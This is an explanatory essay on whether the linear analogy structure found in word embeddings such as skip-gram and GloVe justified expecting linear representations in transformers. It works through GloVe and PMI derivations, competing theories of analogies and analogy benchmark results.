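# Did linear structure in word embeddings justify expecting it in transformers?

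## Word vectors, transformers and what "linear" can mean

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred long, that a language model learns for each word in its vocabulary. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector very close to the one for "queen". Researchers later expected that transformers, the much deeper networks behind current language models, would also represent concepts as directions in space.

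### Word embeddings

A word has the same vector in every context. The offset between two words is one's vector minus the other's, and a relation has a constant offset if this difference is nearly the same for all its word pairs. For example, apple minus apples is close to car minus cars. To answer a question such as "see is to saw as return is to what?", Mikolov, Yih and Zweig added the offset from see to saw to the vector for return, then looked for the word whose vector was closest in direction to the result. They got almost 40% of 8,000 grammatical questions right, where guessing gets a small fraction of a percent. Their vectors came from the input table of a recurrent neural network, which reads text one word at a time and has a nonlinear hidden layer. Two simpler models, skip-gram and GloVe, soon became the usual source of word vectors.

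Skip-gram, which Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, extended and sped up, is the best-known model in the word2vec software. It takes each word of a text in turn and predicts the words within a few positions of it. Every word has two vectors, an input vector v for when it does the predicting and an output vector u for when it is the target. The score of a pair is the dot product u · v: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. A function called the softmax then turns scores into probabilities, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total over the vocabulary:

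p(target o | input i) = exp(u_o · v_i) / Σ_w exp(u_w · v_i)

That total takes a lot of computation when the vocabulary is large. Negative sampling reduces the work by instead training the model to tell a real neighbour from a handful of randomly drawn words. In both versions, the two words' vectors interact only through their dot product.

GloVe starts from a table of counts. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, let X_ik be the number of times word k occurs near word i, and fit

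w_i · w̃_k + b_i + b̃_k ≈ log X_ik

where w and w̃ are again two vectors per word and each b is a single number that belongs to one word. They arrived at this form by asking what a model needs if its offsets are to carry meaning. Skip-gram and GloVe are both log-bilinear models, which means that the log-probability or log-count is, up to added constants, a dot product of two learned vectors. A closely related quantity is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the log of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance.

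### Transformers

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its first component, the token embedding, is a lookup table that gives each position in the text a starting vector. Every layer then adds something to that vector. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, write the rule for GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, as

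x_l = x_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

Here x_l is the vector at one position after layer l. The layer's attention step, which brings in information from other positions, outputs a_l, and a small feed-forward network called a multilayer perceptron outputs m_l. The running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one position and one layer is a hidden state. Unlike a word vector, a hidden state depends on the context.

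*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that layers read from and write to the residual stream linearly. A layer multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix to get its input, then multiplies its result by another matrix and adds it back to the stream. Between these two steps, attention uses a softmax to decide how much each earlier position counts, and the multilayer perceptron passes its values through a nonlinear function. A normalisation step, also nonlinear, rescales the vector before each layer. At the end, a matrix called the unembedding turns the last hidden state into one score for every possible next token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

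Both ends of a transformer resemble a word-embedding model. Without its layers, a transformer is just a token embedding followed by an unembedding, and the best it can do is learn how often one token follows another. Elhage and colleagues note the parallel with early word embeddings. The output step stays log-bilinear however many layers come before it, but the dispute is mostly about what happens in those layers, and GPT-3 has 96 of them.

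### Three claims under one name

People who call a representation linear may mean different things. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three senses, which they call subspace, measurement and intervention, and note that it is not clear in advance how these relate. Research on factual relations adds a fourth sense, and the four can be grouped into three claims.

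- The offset claim: a relation is a constant offset, as with king and queen. Park and colleagues use a looser version, in which the differences between pairs have to point the same way but may vary in length.
- The direction claim: a property, such as whether a text is in French, goes with a direction. A linear probe (a linear classifier or regression that researchers train on hidden states) can read the property off, or adding a suitable vector to the hidden state changes it.
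- The map claim: a relation is an affine map, that is, a matrix W and a constant vector b such that W s + b gives the object's vector for any subject vector s.

This form of the map claim comes from Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. For the relation "plays the instrument", the same matrix W and vector b should take Miles Davis to trumpet and Carol Jantsch to tuba. The subject vector is a hidden state from an intermediate layer, and the object vector is the last hidden state, from which the model produces its answer. Hernandez and colleagues call such a map a linear relational embedding (LRE), after a 2001 scheme by Paccanaro and Hinton that used only a matrix. To find W, they differentiate the model's computation at eight examples and average the results. Their main score is faithfulness, the share of subjects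 for which the LRE gives the same top answer as the full model.

The test has to use new subjects because a matrix has many free entries. Even in two dimensions, an affine map can send any three points that are not on a line to any three points.

A constant offset is an affine map in which W leaves its input unchanged, so the offset claim implies the map claim, but the reverse does not hold. For example, if four subjects sit at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the relation is a quarter turn about the origin, then their objects sit at (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 0). One matrix maps every subject exactly to its object. The offsets, however, are (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (1, 1), which average to zero, so the best constant offset is zero.

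Xia and Kalita found something like this in GPT-J. Across 14 relations between word forms, multiplying by a matrix alone reached 90% faithfulness, and multiplying by a matrix and then adding a vector reached 95%, while adding a constant vector alone could not reproduce the relations. This resembles the quarter turn only roughly, because their subject states come from early and middle layers and their object states from the last layer, whereas the offset from king to queen connects two entries in the same embedding table.

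The direction claim implies neither of the other two. Suppose six words have these vectors:

| Male word | Vector | Female word | Vector | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | (−1, 0) | woman | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| king | (−1, 1) | queen | (1, 3) | (2, 2) |
| uncle | (−1, 2) | aunt | (1, 1) | (2, −1) |

A probe on the first coordinate classifies every word's gender correctly, and adding (2, 0) to any male word moves it to the female side. But the offsets from the three male words to their female counterparts differ, and king plus (2, 0) is aunt, not queen. No affine map sends every male word to its counterpart either, because affine maps preserve midpoints, and king is halfway between man and uncle while queen is not halfway between woman and aunt.

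A constant offset also does not guarantee that a linear probe will work. If man, woman, king and queen are at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, the offset from male to female is always 1, but no single cut-off separates man and king from woman and queen.

The direction claim itself has two parts, and one can hold without the other. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility. Linear representation means that the hidden state is a sum of one vector per feature, each scaled by that feature's value. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe recovers each value. Their example uses two features, cat and happy. Suppose cat contributes (1, 0) and happy contributes (1, 1). A probe along (1, 0) responds equally to both features. The probe (1, −1) isolates cat, since its dot product is 1 with cat's vector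 and 0 with happy's. So the vector that adds cat to the hidden state differs from the vector that reads it, although both exist in this example.

When there are many features, a linear readout for each one may not exist. If a text has at most k features active at a time, the number of dimensions needed to recover them grows roughly in proportion to k when the decoder can be nonlinear, and roughly with the square of k when it must be linear. Linear probes can therefore fail to recover the features even when the hidden state is an exact sum of feature vectors.

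The king and queen example from word vectors is evidence for the offset claim, but probing and steering (changing a model's output by adding a vector to its hidden states) rely on the direction claim. Even within a single network, inferring the direction claim from the offset claim requires further evidence or argument.

### Where in the network

A claim of any of these kinds also needs to specify which part of the transformer it is about. The token embeddings are most similar to word vectors, because they are a table with one context-free entry per token. The intermediate layers hold hidden states that mix in context and are processed further by later layers. The final layer's hidden state goes straight into the unembedding.

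*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) sorts the published findings by these three places and reports a mismatch between theory and experiment. The main theoretical results apply only to the final layer, since they start from the formula that links the last hidden state to the output, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. In one study of a 28-layer model, which covered traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy, probes and added vectors worked best at layer 15. The survey lists the reason as an open problem. Until someone solves it, proofs about the final layer are weak support for methods that work on the middle layers.

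### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the general expectation that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space, the space in which hidden states lie. Lee and colleagues report that the phrase became popular after Elhage and others used it in a 2022 paper on toy models. They counted 11 new papers with the phrase in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

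The usual wording of the hypothesis does not specify how many features it covers, as Smith (2024) pointed out in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*. On the weak form, networks represent as directions some or many of the features they use, while on the strong form they represent all or the vast majority this way. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. Smith also warned that a long list of linear examples is not necessarily strong evidence for the strong form. In a later review of the essay, Smith said that "is wrong" would have made a better title than "could be wrong".

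The weak form has the opposite problem, because hardly anything could refute it. If a feature is plainly not linear, a defender can reply that it was never one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose that a testable claim name the model, the layer, the feature and the data. The claim is then that an affine function of the hidden state at that layer predicts the feature with an average error on those data below a stated tolerance.

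Evidence of linear structure depends on both the feature tested and the test data. A small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello seemed not to encode the board linearly, because probes that had to tell black pieces from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the probes instead had to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99%. GloVe vectors scored 75% on one set of analogy questions and below 30% on a larger one.

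Lee and colleagues also distinguish between forming a representation and using it. A successful probe shows that the network has formed a linear representation of the feature, but the probe may pick up information that plays no part in the model's answer. To find out whether later layers use the representation, researchers have to intervene on it and check whether the output changes as expected.

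The word-vector finding and the expectation about transformers have little in common on the four items. The model changes from a recurrent network or a log-bilinear model to a transformer, and the location changes from a lookup table to hidden states that depend on context. The feature changes from a relation between two words to any property of a text, and the data change from analogy questions about single words to running prose.

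The finding justified the expectation if the evidence available at the time gave good reason for it despite these changes. Whether the expectation came true is a separate question, which probes and steering experiments can help answer by showing that a feature lies along a direction in a transformer. They cannot show that anyone had good reason to predict this from word-vector analogies such as king and queen.

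## How skip-gram and GloVe training produces constant offsets

The training objectives of GloVe and skip-gram tie the difference between two word vectors to how much more often each word in the vocabulary appears near one of the two words than near the other. King minus man equals queen minus woman when these ratios are the same for both pairs. Whether the ratios match depends on how people use the four words, and neither objective contains a term that makes them match.

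### The GloVe derivation

Pennington and colleagues began with the words "ice" and "steam". Let P(k | i) be the probability that a word found near i is the word k. In a corpus of six billion tokens, they measured these values for four choices of k:

| | solid | gas | water | fashion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(k \| ice) | 0.00019 | 0.000066 | 0.0030 | 0.000017 |
| P(k \| steam) | 0.000022 | 0.00078 | 0.0022 | 0.000018 |
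| Ratio | 8.9 | 0.085 | 1.36 | 0.96 |

"Solid" is 8.9 times as common near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" is almost 12 times as common near "steam" as near "ice". The ratio is close to 1 for "water", which is related to both words, and for "fashion", which is related to neither. The separate probabilities are harder to interpret. Of these four words, "water" has by far the highest probability near "ice", but it hardly distinguishes "ice" from "steam".

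Pennington and colleagues concluded that word vectors should encode the ratios. In the most general version, some function F takes the vectors of the two words and the context vector of k, and returns the ratio:

F(w_i, w_j, w̃_k) = P(k | i) / P(k | j)

A vast number of functions could do this, so they narrowed the choice. They first let F depend on the two words only through the difference between their vectors, on the grounds that vector spaces are linear and differences are therefore the natural way to compare two points:

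F(w_i − w_j, w̃_k) = P(k | i) / P(k | j)

The left side now takes two vectors, while the right side is a single number. A neural network could do the conversion, but they rejected this because it would "obfuscate the linear structure we are trying to capture". They took a dot product instead:

F((w_i − w_j) · w̃_k) = P(k | i) / P(k | j)

The next step uses a symmetry. Ice occurs near solid exactly as often as solid occurs near ice, so a model of the counts should still work if words and context words swap roles. As part of restoring this symmetry, they required F to turn differences into ratios, so that F(a − b) = F(a) / F(b). The exponential function does this, and the equation becomes

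w_i · w̃_k = log P(k | i) = log X_ik − log X_i

where X_ik is again the number of times k occurs near i, and X_i is the total for all words near i. Since log X_i does not depend on k, a single number b_i can stand in for it. Adding a matching number b̃_k for the context word completes the symmetry and gives the GloVe equation.

Training fits this equation by weighted least squares. It minimises

J = Σ f(X_ik) (w_i · w̃_k + b_i + b̃_k − log X_ik)²

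over all pairs of words. The weight f(X) is (X/100)^(3/4) for counts below 100 and 1 for larger ones, so rare and noisy pairs count for less. Pairs that never occur together have weight zero and drop out. This matters because the logarithm of zero is undefined and 75–95% of the table consists of zeros.

Pennington and colleagues chose to build linearity into this derivation. A neural network in place of the dot product might have matched the ratios just as well, but nothing would have tied a simple difference between two vectors to a ratio. In *RAND-WALK*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) object that the rule for turning vector differences into ratios assumes the linear relationships instead of explaining them. That description is fair, though Pennington and colleagues were open about the assumption.

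### Skip-gram and pointwise mutual information

Skip-gram's objective contains no ratios or differences, but it leads to a similar equation. Levy and Goldberg's *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* derives the values that the dot products converge to in the negative-sampling version.

Suppose that the corpus contains N pairs of neighbouring words in total, that word i appears in n(i) of them as the input and word o in n(o) as the target, and that the two appear together n(i, o) times. For every real pair, the model also sees m random ones. During training it therefore meets the pair (i, o) as a real example n(i, o) times and, on average, as a random example m · n(i) · n(o) / N times. The model's estimate of the odds that the pair is real is exp(u_o · v_i). The loss is lowest when these odds equal the ratio of the two counts, which means that

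u_o · v_i = log [n(i, o) · N / (n(i) · n(o))] − log m = PMI(i, o) − log m

For example, suppose a pair occurs 50 times where chance would produce 10, and m is 5. It appears in training 50 times as a real pair and about 50 times (5 × 10) as a random one, so the best estimate is even odds that the pair is real, which corresponds to a dot product of 0. The PMI is log 5, and subtracting log m also gives 0.

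Skip-gram thus implicitly factorises a table of shifted PMI values. It finds two sets of vectors whose dot products reproduce the table, without ever computing the table.

The result is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to take its best value independently of the others. Vectors used in practice have far fewer, so training can only approximate those values, and it favors frequent pairs because errors on them add more to the loss. On Wikipedia text with one random word per real pair, Levy and Goldberg found that the loss was 31% away from its optimum with 100 dimensions and 7% away with 1,000.

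The original softmax version of skip-gram gives a similar result. Pennington and colleagues show that its loss, summed over the corpus, measures how far the model's predicted distribution for each word is from the observed one. If the fit were perfect, u_o · v_i would equal log P(o | i) plus a number that depends only on i.

Subtracting one word's equation from another's gives the result that matters for offsets. For an exact fit with negative sampling,

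(v_i − v_j) · u_k = log [P(k | i) / P(k | j)]

The shift log m cancels, as does any term that depends only on the context word, including the one that arises because word2vec draws its random words from a slightly flattened frequency distribution. GloVe satisfies the same equation, except that the right side may also contain a constant that is the same for every k. The figures for ice and steam give their offset a dot product of 2.2 with the context vector for solid, −2.5 with the one for gas and about 0 with the one for fashion.

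### Why this is not yet a parallelogram

Any two words have an offset, and the equation gives its meaning. A constant offset requires more. For king minus man to equal queen minus woman, the text has to satisfy

P(k | king) / P(k | man) = P(k | queen) / P(k | woman)

for every word k in the vocabulary. If "throne" is 50 times as common near king as near man, it must be 50 times as common near queen as near woman, and the same must hold for "horse", "the" and every other word.

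Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, prove that the two conditions are equivalent when skip-gram fits its table exactly. The proof is short. Take the logarithm of both sides, replace each log-ratio with its dot product, and collect the terms:

u_k · [(v_king − v_man) − (v_queen − v_woman)] = 0 for every k

If the context vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector is at right angles to all of them. The expression in square brackets must then be zero, so the two offsets are equal. Each step also works in reverse.

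Training does not enforce the matching ratios, because each term in GloVe's loss involves one pair of words and skip-gram also scores one pair at a time. If English speakers used "queen" mostly for bees and chess pieces, both models would fit the resulting counts just as well, but the parallelogram would disappear.

### Words as bundles of attributes

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for why the ratios match in real text. It assumes that a word's neighbours depend on a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as female or male and royal or common, and that each attribute affects the neighbours independently of the others. The ratio of how often two words occur together to how often they would by chance is then a product of one factor per attribute. The PMI is the logarithm of that ratio, so it is a sum of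 one term per attribute.

A small case with two attributes shows how this works. Let f be +1 for female words and −1 for male ones, let r be +1 for royal words and −1 for common ones, and suppose that

PMI(i, j) = 0.5 · f_i · f_j + 1.0 · r_i · r_j

Words that share a gender attract each other, and words that share a rank attract each other twice as strongly. (The full model has further terms, but they change both offsets in the same way.) The PMI table for four words, with the two differences added below it, is:

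| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| queen | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| man | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| woman | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| king − man | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| queen − woman | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

The two differences are identical because subtracting man from king, or woman from queen, cancels the gender term and leaves only the rank term. Two numbers per word are enough to reproduce the table. If each word's vector is (0.71 f, r) and also serves as its context vector, the dot products equal the PMI values. King is then at (−0.71, 1), man at (−0.71, −1), queen at (0.71, 1) and woman at (0.71, −1), so both offsets are (0, 2).

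The differences match only because the table uses logarithms. Without the logarithm, each entry would be the exponential of the PMI. In the "king" column, king minus man would then be 4.48 − 0.61 = 3.88 (calculated from unrounded values), while queen minus woman would be 1.65 − 0.22 = 1.43. The ratios would still match, since 4.48/0.61 and 1.65/0.22 are both about 7.4.

Independence between the attributes is just as essential. Suppose that royal women have some typical contexts of their own, such as "consort" or "dowager", which neither their gender nor their rank would predict alone. A simple way to model such an interaction is to add the term 0.25 · (f_i r_i) · (f_j r_j) to the PMI. The product f · r is +1 for queen and man and −1 for king and woman, so the two differences become:

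| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king − man | 2.5 | 1.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| queen − woman | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |

A log-bilinear model can still fit this table perfectly if each word gets a third coordinate, 0.5 · f · r. The offset from man to king is then (0, 2, −1) and the offset from woman to queen is (0, 2, 1). These point 53 degrees apart, so the offset is no longer constant even though training has reached its optimum.

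Shorter vectors can hide the problem. If the model has only two numbers per word, the best least-squares fit keeps the two strongest patterns in the table, rank and gender, and drops the interaction, which restores the original parallelogram. This happens only because the interaction is weaker than either attribute. If its coefficient were 0.6 instead of 0.25, the fit would keep the interaction and drop gender.

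Leaving out the logarithm makes the offsets less constant for the same reason. When two factors multiply, the product contains cross-terms, and in the four-word example one of these is an interaction between gender and rank about three-quarters as strong as gender itself. Korchinski and colleagues derive the general case. With PMI, every word's vector is an affine function of its attributes, so the parallelograms are exact however strong the attributes are. With the exponentiated table, analogies are nearly perfect only if the attributes are all weak and similar in strength, and the vectors don't have too many extra dimensions. Adding dimensions brings in the cross-terms and lowers accuracy.

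They tested these predictions on English Wikipedia with a 10,000-word vocabulary. Analogy accuracy was higher with vectors built from the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratios than with vectors built from the ratios themselves. For the log-based vectors, accuracy levelled off as the number of dimensions grew.

Real words do not come in every combination of attributes, and real counts are noisy. The model works despite both. An attribute leaves a consistent pattern across the whole table, and the strength of that pattern grows in proportion to the number of words. Independent random errors mostly cancel, so their effect grows only with the square root of that number. In a simulation with 12 attributes, the analogies survived when Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15% of the possible words, which removes over 97% of the table, and added noise to every remaining entry. An interaction like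 the one between gender and rank does not average out, because it is as systematic as an attribute. Korchinski and colleagues say their model is too simple in some respects, including its treatment of words with several meanings, such as "bank".

### Competing explanations

Real word vectors fit their tables only roughly. When Arora and colleagues fitted vectors to PMI values, the dot products missed their targets by 17% on average. Answering an analogy question involves six such dot products, and the best answer usually beats the runner-up by less than the error. The arithmetic could easily fail, yet it often works. The published explanations differ mainly in what they assume to explain why it works despite these errors.

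Arora and colleagues assume that text is generated from a hidden vector that represents the current topic and changes slowly. At each step, the probability of producing a word grows exponentially with the dot product of its vector and the topic vector. They also assume that the word vectors spread out evenly in all directions. From these assumptions they derive that the PMI of two words is approximately proportional to the dot product of their vectors, even when the vectors have few dimensions, a case that Levy and Goldberg's proof does not cover.

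To derive constant offsets from this, they assume that the ratios match across the pairs of a relation, apart from noise. Each vocabulary word k then gives one noisy equation for the same offset. With 68,430 words and, say, 300 dimensions, there are over 200 equations for each unknown, so most of the noise averages out. They prove that the relative error shrinks by a factor of √(d/n) for d dimensions and n words, or about one fifteenth here. This would explain why low-dimensional vectors do better on analogies than high-dimensional ones.

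The assumption that word vectors are evenly spread has drawn the most criticism. Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, found that skip-gram vectors crowd into a narrow cone, and that the degree of crowding depends on the ratio of real to random examples. Korchinski and colleagues add that perfectly even vectors would make all the main patterns in the PMI table equally strong, whereas in Wikipedia their strengths vary widely. Neither finding refutes the averaging argument, which only requires that no direction in the space be almost empty. Arora and colleagues' measurements indicate that skip-gram and GloVe vectors both meet this condition. The derivation of the PMI formula relies on the stronger assumption of even spread, so it is more vulnerable to these findings.

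Another explanation starts from paraphrase. Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017), in *Skip-Gram − Zipf + Uniform = Vector Additivity*, treat a word as a paraphrase of a set of words if the same neighbours surround both. For example, "king" might paraphrase "man" and "royal" together. They show that the vector of the paraphrase is the sum of the vectors in the set, provided that all words are equally frequent. This assumption, the "Uniform" in the title, is far from true, since a few words in any language are vastly more common than the rest, a pattern known as Zipf's law.

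*Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) keeps the idea of paraphrase but drops the assumption that words are equally frequent. It interprets "man is to king as woman is to queen" to mean that the pair {woman, king} paraphrases the pair {man, queen}. This means that the words surrounding woman and king when they occur together have the same distribution as the words surrounding man and queen when they occur together. The paper then shows that queen's row in the PMI table exactly equals king's row minus man's plus woman's, plus error terms. One term measures how imperfect the paraphrase is, and the others measure statistical dependence within each pair. The equation carries over to word vectors if compressing the rows roughly preserves sums.

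Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, tested the paraphrase explanation on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Only 16% of the word pairs it requires for a standard set of analogies occurred together within their five-word window, and the error terms were undefined for the rest. Skip-gram vectors trained on the same text with the same window still did about as well on the analogies as expected.

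Where the terms were defined, Fournier and Dunbar ranked all pairs of common words by how well they paraphrased one side of each analogy. The pair on the other side should have ranked near the top, but on average it ranked in the millions, behind pairs unrelated to the analogy. Counts of three words together are sparse in a corpus of this size, so the individual rankings are noisy, but the test is still strong evidence against paraphrase as the reason the analogies work. Allen and Hospedales' equation is still algebraically correct, but it does not explain why the errors should add up to something small.

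Ethayarajh and colleagues explain constant offsets without assuming that vectors are evenly spread or that words are equally frequent. Besides the theorem on matching ratios, they prove a condition on how often a relation's words occur together. They show that the distance between two words' vectors is determined by the score PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y), where p(x, y) is the probability of the two words occurring together. If a relation has a constant offset, this distance is the same for all its pairs, so their scores must be the same too.

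These results depend on a different set of idealised assumptions. The model must fit its table exactly, each word's context vector must be a scaled copy of its word vector, and every word must be equally likely to reappear near itself. The results hold only loosely in practice, where the correlation between the score and the squared distance was about 0.5. Still, vector arithmetic tended to solve relations more easily when their pairs had more uniform scores.

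None of these theories derives constant offsets from the training objective alone. Arora and colleagues assume matching ratios, Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an exact parallelogram requires them, and the paraphrase theories use another condition on the text instead. Korchinski and colleagues derive the matching ratios from a model in which attributes act independently, but that independence is also a claim about language, and their evidence for it is mostly indirect.

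### Analogies without a trained model

If the matching ratios come from the text, they should be detectable without any training. *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) tested this with vectors made directly from counts. Each word's vector had one entry for every context, meaning a particular word at a particular position, such as "majesty" one place before. With a vocabulary of 189,533 words and four positions, each vector had roughly 750,000 entries, nearly all zero.

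Each entry in these vectors was a PMI value, with negative values set to zero, though some later accounts call the entries raw counts. The logarithm had therefore already been applied, but the vectors were not learned or compressed.

The count vectors solved many of the same analogies as skip-gram vectors trained on the same text. With addition and subtraction, they answered 45% of the questions correctly on the larger of two test sets and 29% on the other, compared with 63% and 54% for skip-gram. This arithmetic is equivalent to summing similarities between words, and Levy and Goldberg replaced the sum with a product so that one large similarity could not dominate the others. The gap nearly disappeared, with count vectors scoring 68% and 57% and skip-gram scoring 67% and 59%. Levy and Goldberg concluded that training preserves regularities already in the co-occurrence table and does not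 discover new ones.

The product method multiplies a candidate word's similarities to king and woman, then divides by its similarity to man. Queen can score highest even when the four words are far from forming a parallelogram, so the method does not test for a constant offset. On the additive method, which is closer to the offset claim, skip-gram was well ahead. So the text contains the relations, but compression into a few hundred dimensions seems to make the offsets more nearly constant. Arora and colleagues' averaging argument would predict this, as would the four-word example in which shorter vectors dropped the interaction.

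People can also read count vectors. The vector for *king* had 51,409 non-zero contexts, and the three strongest were parts of monarchs' names, such as "Adulyadej" two words after *king*. Levy and Goldberg found that the strongest contexts shared by *woman* and *queen* were the names of historical women, and that the most common included "she" and "her". An attribute such as female thus corresponds to many contexts, each contributing a little.

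This makes it less surprising that word vectors can solve analogies even when the paired words never occur together in the training text. *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings* (Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos, 2020), as described by Korchinski and colleagues, tested this with relations such as male to female. The experiment removed the passages in which a relation's pairs, like king and queen or actor and actress, occur together. Vectors trained on the remaining text still solved the analogies.

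The model learns the offset from king to queen mainly from how both words relate to all the others, rather than from sentences that mention both. When Korchinski and colleagues repeated the experiment on their own Wikipedia table, deleting the entries for the pairs in question, accuracy hardly fell. Their model explains this result. With eight attributes, it has 256 words and a table of 65,536 entries. Removing every pair that differs only in gender deletes just 256 entries, or 0.4%, and leaves those that relate king and queen to other words.

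### What the objective contributes and what the text contributes

The objective links ratios to differences. Both models fit the dot product of two words' vectors to a logarithm, so two word pairs with the same ratios get the same offset, at least when the fit is good. This linearity is a deliberate part of GloVe's design and a by-product of skip-gram's softmax or negative sampling. The objective is also fit using vectors with only a few hundred entries, which averages out noise and discards weak interactions between attributes.

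The matching ratios come from the text. No choice of dot product or logarithm can make king relate to man as queen relates to woman if people do not use the words that way. In the example with the interaction, the offsets are unequal although the objective is at its optimum. Even count vectors, which involve no training, show many of the same relations.

A constant offset needs both a regularity in the text and a model that turns equal ratios into equal differences, so no experiment yields a percentage for how much each contributes. The second requirement follows from the equations of a log-bilinear model, but not from those of a transformer's intermediate layers, even if the transformer trains on the same text.

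## How much the word-vector results say about other networks

The link between matching ratios and constant offsets follows from the equations of skip-gram and GloVe, but the first offsets to attract attention came from the recurrent network of Mikolov and colleagues, which has a nonlinear hidden layer. The objection that the training objective nearly builds in linearity is therefore weaker against that experiment than against skip-gram and GloVe, which later made the result famous.

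### The recurrent network of 2013

The network predicted the next word of a text, as many language models still do. At each step t it computed

s(t) = f(U w(t) + W s(t−1))

y(t) = g(V s(t))

Here w(t) is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the current word, so U w(t) is the column of the matrix U that serves as the word's vector. The network adds this vector to a transformed copy of the previous hidden layer, which carries information about the earlier text, and passes the sum through f, the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), to get the new hidden layer s(t). The softmax g turns the scores V s(t) into probabilities for the next word.

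The recurrent network's final step is log-bilinear, as in a transformer, but the word vectors in U pass through the sigmoid before they enter its dot products. Subtracting one word's equation from another's isolates the difference between their vectors in skip-gram, but in the recurrent network it gives a difference between two sigmoids, which also depends on the earlier text. Equal ratios in the text therefore do not guarantee equal offsets in U.

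The network may still have favoured offsets to some extent. For inputs z between −1 and 1, the sigmoid stays within 0.02 of the straight line 0.5 + z/4. If most of the sigmoid's inputs fell in that range, the scores would be almost linear in the word vectors, and the network would behave much like a log-bilinear model. The curve flattens further out, so moving z from 4 to 5 raises the sigmoid by only 0.01, compared with 0.23 for moving it from 0 to 1. Mikolov and colleagues do not report the range of the sigmoid's inputs in their network.

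The network learned its vectors from 320 million words of broadcast news and was tested on 8,000 grammatical questions, 1,000 for each of eight patterns. Typical questions were "good is to better as rough is to what?" and "year is to years as law is to what?". For comparison, latent semantic analysis, an older method that compresses a table of which words occur in which documents, was trained on the same text.

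| Dimensions | Recurrent network | Latent semantic analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 16.2% | 12.8% |
| 320 | 28.5% | 16.5% |
| 640 | 34.7% | 11.3% |
| 1,600 (several networks combined) | 39.6% | – |

Latent semantic analysis also approximates its table with dot products but did not produce good offsets, so a linear method alone is not enough. The recurrent network's results were uneven. Its combined vectors were right on 62% of verb questions but only 29% of noun questions and 24% of adjective questions.

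A second comparison used word vectors published by other researchers, on the 6,632 questions whose words were in every model's vocabulary. A 100-dimensional log-bilinear model by Mnih and Hinton scored 18.7%, close to the 19.0% of the 80-dimensional recurrent network, though it was trained on only 37 million words, roughly a ninth as many as the recurrent network. Vectors from another neural network, by Collobert and Weston, scored 5.0%. Because the training texts differed, the effect of architecture can't be isolated. The results are consistent with the idea that log-bilinear models produce offsets more readily than other networks, and Collobert and Weston's score suggests that a neural network can learn useful word vectors without learning offsets that solve analogies.

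None of the 8,000 questions involved king and queen, or gender at all. Mikolov and colleagues tested relations of meaning separately, using a task in which a model ranks word pairs by how well they exemplify a relation. For example, the ranking might depend on how closely the relation between clothing and shirt matches the one between dish and bowl. The rank correlation with the reference order was 0.275, higher than the best earlier system's 0.230 but still modest.

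The main limit of the experiment is that its vectors were input weights, like a transformer's token embeddings. Mikolov and colleagues did not look for offsets or directions in s(t), the equivalent of a transformer's hidden state. The experiment thus shows that offsets can arise in the input weights of a network with a nonlinear layer, but it does not show that they arise in that layer's output.

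### What the analogy scores measure

After 2013, the standard test of offsets was a collection of 19,544 analogy questions known as the Google set. Pennington and colleagues reported a score of 75% for GloVe on this test. In *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) trained GloVe with the original settings on about five billion words. Their vectors scored 80.4% on the Google set but 28.5% on their own Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS).

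BATS has 99,200 questions on 40 relations, with 50 word pairs for each. Ten relations are inflections (student, students), ten are derivations (life, lifeless), ten are dictionary relations such as synonymy (sofa, couch), and ten concern general knowledge (Athens, Greece). The Google set is much less balanced. Pairs of capitals and countries make up 57% of its questions about meaning, and these are among the easiest. In tests by Gladkova and colleagues, a model built from PMI values reached 79% on capitals at its best settings, but only 25% on male and female words such as actor and actress, and 0% on animals and their shelters, such as fox and den. GloVe did well and badly on much the same relations.

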